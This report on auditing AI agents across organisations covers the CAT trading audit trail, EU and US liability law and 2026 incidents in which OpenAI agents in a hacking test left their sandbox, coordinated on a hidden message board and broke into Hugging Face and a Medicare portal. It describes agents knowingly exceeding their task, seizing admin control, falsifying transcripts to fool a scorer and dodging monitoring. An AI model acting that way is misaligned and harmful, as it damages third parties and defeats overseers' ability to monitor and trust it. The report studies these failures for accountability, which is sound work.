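A customer number still allows regulators to follow one person's trades across every broker, so the remaining records aren't strongly anonymous. Somebody who knew the time and size of a few of Ana's trades might be able to find her number and then see the rest. The customer number is also calculated from a social security number, which has nine digits and therefore at most a billion possible values. An attacker able to repeat the calculation could try them all. The SEC approved a revised method of generating customer numbers in March 2026.

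When regulators need a name, they now have to ask the broker, usually through an electronic blue-sheet request, and the broker has ten business days to answer. Having to ask protects privacy somewhat, because officials can't browse people by name and every request leaves a record. But the Financial Information Forum, an industry group, warned the SEC that one blue-sheet response may contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers, attached to particular transactions. Removing names from the CAT has therefore kept regulators dependent on an older system that may be less secure.

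Pooling the records also creates a single valuable target, which PeerReview avoids by leaving each log with its owner. The CAT's rules require encryption, multi-factor authentication and logs of who searched for what, and they prohibit commercial use. The SEC still asked the public in April 2026 how to stop an insider from monitoring someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". Competitive animus is a risk because most of the exchanges with access are for-profit companies that compete with one another, and sometimes with the firms they regulate.

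### Who should pay and who should decide

The exchanges and FINRA have charged brokers a fee for each share traded. In September 2025 the fee was $0.000009 per share, according to CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2025), so a trade of 1,000 shares cost a broker less than one cent. Brokers objected less to the fee on a single trade than to other organisations setting the budget and passing much of the cost on to them.

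Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association challenged the CAT funding plan that the SEC had approved in 2023. On 25 July 2025, a federal appeals court set the plan aside. The court put its decision on hold to give the SEC time for an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The ruling did not order the CAT to shut down.

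CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) assumed no income, because the hold had not been extended and no new funding plan was in place. The company had a reserve of $119 million against planned spending of $156 million, so it would have run out of money in the third quarter of 2026. The SEC approved a new funding plan on 16 March 2026, and the American Securities Association and others went back to court eight days later.

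On 27 March the SEC approved changes that it expected to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget (SEC, 2026). The operators no longer have to link orders provisionally before the final deadline unless a regulator asks them to. They can also stop collecting rejected messages and delete all data older than three years.

The last of these savings could hinder investigators. The authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the crash. If a similar case in shares took as long to come to light, the CAT's copy of the orders would be gone unless a regulator had saved it for another purpose.

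Critics and defenders of the CAT moved closer together in 2026. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that the exchanges told the SEC that "no realistic fallback" could replace the system. FINRA (2026) defended a consolidated trail as essential to oversight. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and banks, blames "insular decision making" for the overspending and asks the SEC to run the system and pay for it from its own budget.

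FINRA has made a similar complaint about governance. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, even when one company owns several exchanges. By FINRA's count, four corporate groups held 21 of the 27 votes. A firm could therefore have to pay for decisions it had little power to change.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the audit trail by replacing Rule 613. Under the new rule, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information to the SEC or an operator it chooses, according to the SEC's announcement (2026). Congress would fund the SEC's costs. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so the existing arrangement remains in force for now.

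National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* points out that the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which are likely to pass them on to brokers and investors, so the same people may end up paying. Accountability would change because Congress would approve the budget and one agency would answer for how it was spent. The proposal would also replace the present limits on error rates with a requirement that firms keep written procedures for correcting errors and review them every year.

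### What AI agents lack

An auditor of AI agents could copy the CAT's method of linking orders fairly easily. The sender and receiver of each task would both report the same number for it, as in the trace identifiers that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose. It would be much harder to recreate the conditions that make firms send complete and comparable reports.

Brokers and exchanges must be licensed, so the SEC knows who they are. The exchanges and FINRA enforce the rules on their own members, and a firm that refuses to report can lose its right to trade. A company usually needs no licence to connect an AI agent to somebody else's. A missing report would be hard to notice in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, because nobody has a list of who should have sent one.

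Stock orders also fit a standard message format. An order has a symbol, a quantity and usually a price, and detailed specifications define what to report at each event. Even so, the CAT receives data in several formats and has to convert them, which the SEC's staff say makes the data harder to interpret. The SEC is considering whether to require FIX, an existing industry standard. AI agents often exchange free text, and a common format for them would have to cover prescriptions, purchases, software changes and any new tasks people give them.

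Finally, the SEC can compel firms to keep records and hand them over. Germany's petrol-station database depends on a similar obligation. No single regulator has this power over AI agents in every industry and country where they interact. A health regulator might be able to require reports from all three companies in the medicine chain, but it would have less authority over a foreign company that supplied one of their models. The CAT has a similar problem within one country, because it covers the shares that crashed in 2010 but not the futures whose sale set off the fall.

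## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

AI agents had no equivalent of the CAT in 2026. When agents entered other organisations' systems that year, investigators had to combine the records afterwards, and some of the affected organisations didn't know there was anything to investigate.

The best-documented case is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In this test, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves success. Some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

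### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to separate real security alerts from harmless ones. The company cut off the attackers on 13 July and told the public three days later. For its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and distinguish real damage from decoys.

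Hugging Face also recognised that an autonomous system was carrying out the attack, but it couldn't tell which model the system used or who was running it. It suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It didn't mention that a leading AI developer might be running a test. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

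Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models. The providers' safety systems blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the systems couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The outside investigators who later worked at OpenAI had the same problem until OpenAI gave them a model without the filters.

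Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which is quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The company could look further back because, while stopping the intrusion, it had recovered some of the agents' logs from another organisation's sandbox, which the agents had used as a staging point. In the timeline, Hugging Face still referred to the attacker as "the agent", in the singular. Its servers had recorded the commands, but the messages in which hundreds of agents planned them were on a server inside OpenAI.

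### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of trouble weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using such a board in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had made an internal software service unavailable, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

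OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report of 26 August that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at the time. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios concludes from the report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Some staff had seen the board and others had investigated the compromised service, but the people with the most authority had not combined the findings. Records can evidently stay separate within one company too, even when no contract or trade secret prevents anyone from comparing them.

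OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, which covers agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The outside investigators' brief didn't include assessing the company's safeguards.

### Three matches on 20 July

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company had yet connected the attack with OpenAI's agents.

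Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to an account with an outside storage provider, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, where the agents had been keeping files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Three pieces of evidence then matched:

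| Evidence | What OpenAI had found | What Hugging Face had found |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Several among the agents' stored files | It had already replaced two of them because of the attack |
| Storage account | The agents' account at Organization 1 | The same account |
| Server name | The service that hosted the agents' message board | The same name |

The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since two unrelated thieves can steal the same password. The shared account and server name made a coincidence much less likely. Together, these details served the same purpose as the order numbers in the CAT, but nobody had designed them for it, and more careful attackers might not have left them behind.

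A few credentials and names were enough for the companies to make the connection, so they didn't need to exchange their full logs. This suggests that organisations could routinely compare this kind of evidence without disclosing much about their business.

OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July. In its public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later technical report, however, the alert of 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems and came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

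By then, Hugging Face had filed a complaint with law enforcement about the attacker, which turned out to be OpenAI, one of its customers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### What the outside investigators could examine

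OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and describe their access in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI had selected them |
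|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | By searching for signs of the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The investigators asked how the selection worked and ran more experiments |
| 15–16 August | Another 1,196, some of them duplicates | By searching for agents that had used the main message board |

The method of selection affects what an auditor can conclude. A search for signs of the intrusion finds agents that attacked Hugging Face but tends to miss those that used the message board without joining the attack, so the resulting sample can't be used to estimate what share of the agents took part. The investigators pointed out this gap in their draft reports, and OpenAI responded by supplying the larger set. The investigators say this led them to revise their report significantly.

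They also received a copy of the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation covered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. It did not cover the extent of the security breach, the origins of the behaviour in training, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so they did not verify it.

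OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public one. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit worrying that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say this influenced some of their editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but they rely on companies' goodwill for future invitations, whereas an SEC investigator doesn't need a broker's goodwill to investigate again.

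According to The Decoder, METR itself has called for further, independent investigations to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges these could take weeks or months.

### What the transcripts showed together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues combined the transcripts with the message board and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

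The attack grew out of contributions by different agents:

1. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials.
2. On 10 July, another agent found working credentials and shared them.
3. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and shared that too.
4. A third agent confirmed the weakness, and a fourth created a place on the board to organise the work.
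5. By that afternoon, most of the agents active on the board had joined.

An auditor with only the first transcript would have seen a request for help. Each of the other transcripts was also incomplete on its own, because many agents used discoveries that originated in another agent's transcript. To reconstruct what had happened, the investigators had to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

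One agent did much of the coordinating. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that could be traced back to it. The search for Hugging Face credentials, however, came from the agent that had started the board and was apparently not among the coordinating agent's main priorities, even though the coordinating agent would be an obvious suspect for anyone looking for a single culprit.

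Nobody could test whether correcting one agent's step would have prevented the attack, because investigators couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, which was a sensible safety measure but ruled out the kind of replay that Audita relies on. Even if one agent's step had been corrected, another might well have taken the same step a few hours later, since hundreds of similar agents were looking for the same kind of shortcut.

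The agents' written reasoning also showed that many knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Hundreds of transcripts contained evidence of the attack while it was happening, but no person at OpenAI was reading them.

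### How reliable the combined record is

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that these transcripts recorded a little over 90% of all activity on the board. The rest was missing, partly because some of the agents' computers had restarted and lost recent entries. The copy of the board also didn't include agents' communication through other channels.

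Each transcript also had only an approximate start and end time, with no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The CAT's investigators can avoid most of this estimation because of its rules on clocks.

The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence, which was a more unusual problem. They expected ExploitGym's scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. More than 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such false entry. The false entries that investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the search is known to have missed some.

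Agents may also have been able to alter the board. They had administrator access to its server by 19 July, at least a day before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed anything important, but can't rule it out. Signed hashes, as in PeerReview, would have revealed later changes to the board. But an auditor would need a separate record from the machine that ran the commands to detect a false one in a transcript.

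The investigators also depended on AI to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and once reported nonexistent differences between datasets.

The AI analyst could also be too charitable. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it temporary diagnostics. The analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the account might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the analysts lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if they had.

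The rough numbers of agents and messages are fairly reliable because two sets of records support them. Claims about what the agents wanted are less certain because they depend more on the AI analysts' judgement. Both sets of records came from OpenAI. The investigators compared the agents with one another but did not independently check the records against Hugging Face's logs.

### Disagreement about the motive

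Hugging Face believed the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gave the same explanation in its statement of 21 July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

Hugging Face's explanation was reasonable given what it could see, because the only customer content the attackers had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a similar test. But the agents' messages show that within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flags, so they hardly needed to steal them. They didn't submit these flags because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. According to the investigators, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have achieved perfect scores without attacking anyone.

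The disagreement about the agents' motives is narrower than the headlines suggest. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts at the tasks. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

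Fortune (2026) quotes a third interpretation from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline. He thinks the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously finding out what it could do.

The companies revised other parts of their accounts as evidence came in. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions are acceptable if the organisations date them, because readers can then see what each organisation knew at the time. Dating revisions is good practice for any audit that starts with partial records.

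### Many contributors, but one company in control

Several organisations contributed to the attack. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which gave agents a reason to look for other routes. The software service that OpenAI used had flaws its developer didn't know about. People had left working credentials on public websites. Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses, which it has since fixed.

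Under the NESS condition, most of these could count as causes, but they were far from equal in knowledge and control. Hugging Face says that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test. Only OpenAI knew that its agents had already taken over an internal service, and only OpenAI could have stopped the tests on 27 June or declined to restart them on 7 July. OpenAI was therefore the company best placed to prevent the attack, even though no single agent caused it.

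Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the main American law against hacking.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems itself, but the Australian government learned of an intrusion into its own only because OpenAI reported it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

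The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records. The government described the impact as minor.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on 23 November. The dates are in Australian time, which puts the break-in early on 19 June.

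| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's security team reads the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The Prime Minister's office and national security officials have been informed | Nine days after the email | About a week |

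OpenAI caused most of the delay. It found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and then took at least four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It wrote to a public address for reporting security flaws, and the government then took more than a week to pass the news to the officials who would have to respond.

Services Australia and OpenAI also had very different evidence. Services Australia could see requests to a public website that required no account or password. The Prime Minister said the portal had blocked some of them, but blocked requests are not unusual on a public website, and they need not show that the visitor is an AI agent with a reason to keep trying. OpenAI's transcript contained the agent's task, its failed attempts and how it got around the blocks. The transcript alone was enough to detect the break-in, but nobody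 examined it for weeks.

A monitor at Services Australia might have caught a larger attack, as Hugging Face did when agents carried out thousands of actions in its systems, but the Medicare agent did far less. Organisations therefore depend particularly on the developer to find small incidents among a huge number of harmless runs and then decide to report them.

The government's first account needed correction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the Deputy Prime Minister saying the agent's contact with three other sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". He was right that the agent obtained only public information from the Institute, if the later timeline is correct, but it had tried to get more, and a log of successful downloads would not show those attempts.

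### What the parliamentary hearing established

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised before an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October and agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

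Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to discuss with technical staff. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even when its information was incomplete.

The Hugging Face case supports that change. OpenAI didn't understand the attack on 20 July, but Hugging Face needed only a few credentials to recognise the connection. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia in August with the time of the visit and the addresses of the pages involved, the agency could have searched its own logs while OpenAI continued its review. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and an organisation that receives many may start to ignore them. But the agency can't investigate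 a breach until it knows about it, and it can check its records to find out whether a notice was a false alarm.

OpenAI said it now monitors models in real time during training. Kwon told the committee that this monitoring had allowed the company to report another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. One quick notification is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many incidents the monitoring misses.

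OpenAI said it was searching about 50 petabytes of its own data for past incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Anthropic, whose agents have also hacked other organisations, told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of its own transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

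The hearing established when OpenAI knew and why it waited, but didn't provide an independent account of everything the agents had done. The Australian government had set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with the help of the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency. It was also examining whether the breach had broken the country's law and considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would support.

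### When another organisation runs the test

OpenAI developed the models that attacked Hugging Face and also ran the test. If a developer hires a contractor to run the test instead, an auditor also needs the contractor's records. The contractor knows which targets it gave the agent and how it set up the network. The developer may hold the agent's reasoning, and the affected company has its own server logs.

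Dubach reports that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models, as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Separating the events prevents an auditor from blaming one group of agents for another's actions, but it doesn't settle whether the developer or the tester should have kept the agents contained.

In May 2026, one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life. The report doesn't say who set up the test or who was responsible for keeping the model within it, so it gives no basis for dividing responsibility between a developer and a contractor.

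The contract for such a test could state who confirms that every target belongs to the test, who watches the agents and can stop them, and who warns an outside organisation if the agents reach its systems. If no one is assigned to give that warning, a developer and a contractor could each have evidence of a break-in and assume the other had already told the victim.

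## European and American law when several companies supply the parts

A developer and a contractor can agree by contract which of them pays for an accident, but the contract doesn't bind an injured outsider. Outsiders have to rely on the general law, and they can often get compensation under it before anyone has fully explained what went wrong.

In the classic American case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third man, who was hit in the eye and couldn't tell whose gun the shot came from. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he hadn't caused the injury. The rule relied on both hunters having been careless, so it would not have helped a victim who knew that one of them had been careless but not which one.

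Under European law, the victim of a defective product doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product, even if the customer only uses it online. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A component can be a physical part, software or a digital service that the product needs in order to work.

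### A fire and three suppliers

Suppose a family buys a heating system from company A. A's AI agent sets the boiler's temperature, software from company B reads the sensors, and a safety program from company C is meant to switch the boiler off if it overheats. One night, B's software reports 60 °C when the water is far hotter. A's agent keeps heating the water even though the reading hasn't changed for hours, and C's program doesn't react. The resulting fire does €90,000 of damage to the house and furniture. If any one of the three had worked properly, there would have been no fire.

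Under the directive, the family can claim from A, as the manufacturer of the whole system, or from the manufacturer of a component that made the system defective. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly liable, so the family can recover the full €90,000 from any one of them, though only once. To claim from A, the family has to prove the damage, a defect in the system and the causal link between them, but not which component failed.

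The directive also makes this proof easier:

1. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order A to disclose relevant evidence that A holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
2. The court presumes that the system was defective if A fails to disclose the evidence, if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
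3. If the defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage, the court presumes that it did so here.
4. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the family needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes them.

A can try to rebut each presumption. If a heating system sets fire to a house in normal use, that is probably an obvious malfunction, so the family might win without reading any logs.

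### What the shared record is worth to company A

After paying the family, A can seek contributions from B and C. The directive leaves the shares to national law. Suppose the court divides the cost equally among the companies it finds liable, which matches the Shapley shares when all three failures were necessary. The family receives €90,000 in every row of this table:

| Situation | A's final cost | B's final cost | C's final cost |
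|---|---|---|---|
| The record proves all three failures | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| A can prove C's failure but not B's | €45,000 | €0 | €45,000 |
| A can prove neither | €90,000 | €0 | €0 |
| The record is complete, but B is bankrupt and the others share its part | €45,000 | €0 | €45,000 |
| The record is complete, but A has waived its claims against B | €60,000 | €0 | €30,000 |

A complete record therefore saves A up to €60,000. The record matters more in this second dispute than in the first, because the presumptions exist to help injured people. National law governs A's claim against B, so A may have to prove B's failure without the presumptions.

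German and French law both divide a bankrupt company's share among the solvent ones, as in the fourth row. The waiver in the last row reflects a special rule for small software suppliers. If B was a small company when it put its software on the market and A agreed in their contract not to seek recourse from B, A can't seek it after the fire.

B also has a defence if the defect came from A's design or instructions. A may, for example, have asked for an hourly average, which hid the sudden rise in temperature. An auditor could find the misleading figure in a log of the messages between the two programs, but would also need A's specification to find out who had decided to use an average.

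### Losses and people outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

Several losses are excluded:

- the defective product itself, so the family can't claim the price of the heating system
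- property that the owner uses exclusively for work
- data used for professional purposes
- financial loss without covered damage, and breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own

The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product can still be liable for the whole product.

These limits exclude many of the harms that agents are likely to do to one another's owners. The worker hit by the driverless vehicle could claim, but the company whose warehouse spaces went to somebody else could not. Neither could Hugging Face, even if European law had applied to the attack. Companies in this position depend on contracts or on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

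In the medicine chain, the patient has a covered injury, but nobody sold her the whole chain, so she must show that at least one company's agent was itself defective. Her best argument is that the directive requires courts to consider how a product will foreseeably interact with other products. An incomplete form from another company's software is easy to foresee, so a prescribing agent that treats a blank as "no allergy" may well be defective. The prescribing company couldn't reduce its liability to her by pointing out that the diagnostic company also made a mistake.

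### A deadline that many countries have approached slowly

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The original text applied the directive to products marketed after that date and the old rules to products marketed before it, so neither covered products marketed on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by changing the starting point to "after 8 December 2026".

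The first country adopted its implementing law around the turn of the year, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of the member states had published draft laws in June. Delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a victim normally can't enforce it directly against a company. In a country that misses the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't simply replace that law with the directive.

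National laws will also differ. For example, governments may decide whether a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect.

### AI Act duties that stop at the company's boundary

The directive requires a defendant to disclose the evidence it holds, but it doesn't generally require a company to create logs. The EU AI Act does require logs for high-risk systems, but in 2026 legislators postponed this requirement and the other high-risk rules described here. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

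Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it at work.

| Duty | Who must perform it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it records relevant events automatically | Provider | An identifier shared with other companies' agents |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer, each for logs under its control | Logs that a supplier controls |
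| Agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply | Provider and its suppliers | Companies that exchange data without supplying each other |
| Monitor the system and report a serious incident to the provider and the authorities | Deployer | Warnings to other companies whose agents took part |
| Report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it | Provider | A report to the victim |

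The written agreement is the closest the Act comes to linking two companies. If A's heating system were high-risk, A would need an agreement with B that gave A enough information to meet its own obligations. That might include access to B's logs, but the Act doesn't require B to record every handoff. Most suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from the agreement requirement, although suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not.

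The companies in the medicine chain might not need such an agreement, even if all three agents were high-risk, because the diagnostic company only sends the prescribing agent a form and doesn't supply it with a part.

An authority that received reports from all three companies could combine them. But a company has to report only after it establishes a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or the reasonable likelihood of such a link. A pharmacy that sees only a correct dose and a blank allergy field might not recognise its part in the accident.

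The AI Act can also affect compensation. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give a product without legally required logging as an example of one that breaks a mandatory safety rule. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a missing log could therefore help the victim, because the court may presume a defect. Without the log, the companies would still have little evidence for dividing the cost among themselves.

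### What California's AB 316 rules out

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI agents. California's AB 316, which Baker Botts describes as narrow but targeted, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies.

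If the medicine chain operated in California, AB 316 would prevent the companies from blaming an AI agent's independent decision. The prescribing company could still blame the diagnostic company for the blank field, and the diagnostic company could reply that a careful prescriber would have asked about it. AB 316 doesn't decide which of them should pay.

Under a measure that California voters approved in 1986, defendants in comparative-fault cases are jointly liable for economic losses, but each pays only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain.

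Suppose the patient has $60,000 in medical costs and lost wages and $30,000 for pain. A jury puts 50% of the fault on the diagnostic company, 30% on the prescribing company and 20% on the pharmacy. If the diagnostic company is bankrupt, she can recover the full $60,000 from either of the other two, but for pain she can recover only $9,000 from the prescribing company and $6,000 from the pharmacy. She receives $75,000 and loses $15,000. The percentages affect how much she recovers as well as how much each company owes, so a poor record can cost her money even after she has proved that all three were at fault.

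### The Hawley-Murphy bill

US federal law on computer hacking is hard to apply to AI agents because it generally requires intent. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent was breaking into anything. Plaintiffs are trying other laws, and a non-profit has sued OpenAI over its agents' conduct under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws.

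Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Republican and a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would cover two kinds of company:

- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.
- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

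Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop offenders. Dickinson Wright still described the bill as pending on 9 November.

The events of 2026 give the bill's supporters a good argument. A company can foresee that an agent trained to hack may attack the wrong target, and it can build stronger barriers than any potential victim can demand. In an earlier MeriTalk article, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley predicts that developers would give training more attention if they knew they would be liable.

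The main objection is that almost any agent good at programming can also hack to some extent. Most developers would therefore have "reason to know", and their liability would depend on what courts considered reasonable safeguards. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation, arguing that it could slow American technological development.

The bill's division between operators and developers would be useful when one company builds an agent and another tests it, because neither could avoid liability merely by blaming the other. But the bill concerns hacking, so it would not help the patient in the medicine chain or the family whose house burned down.

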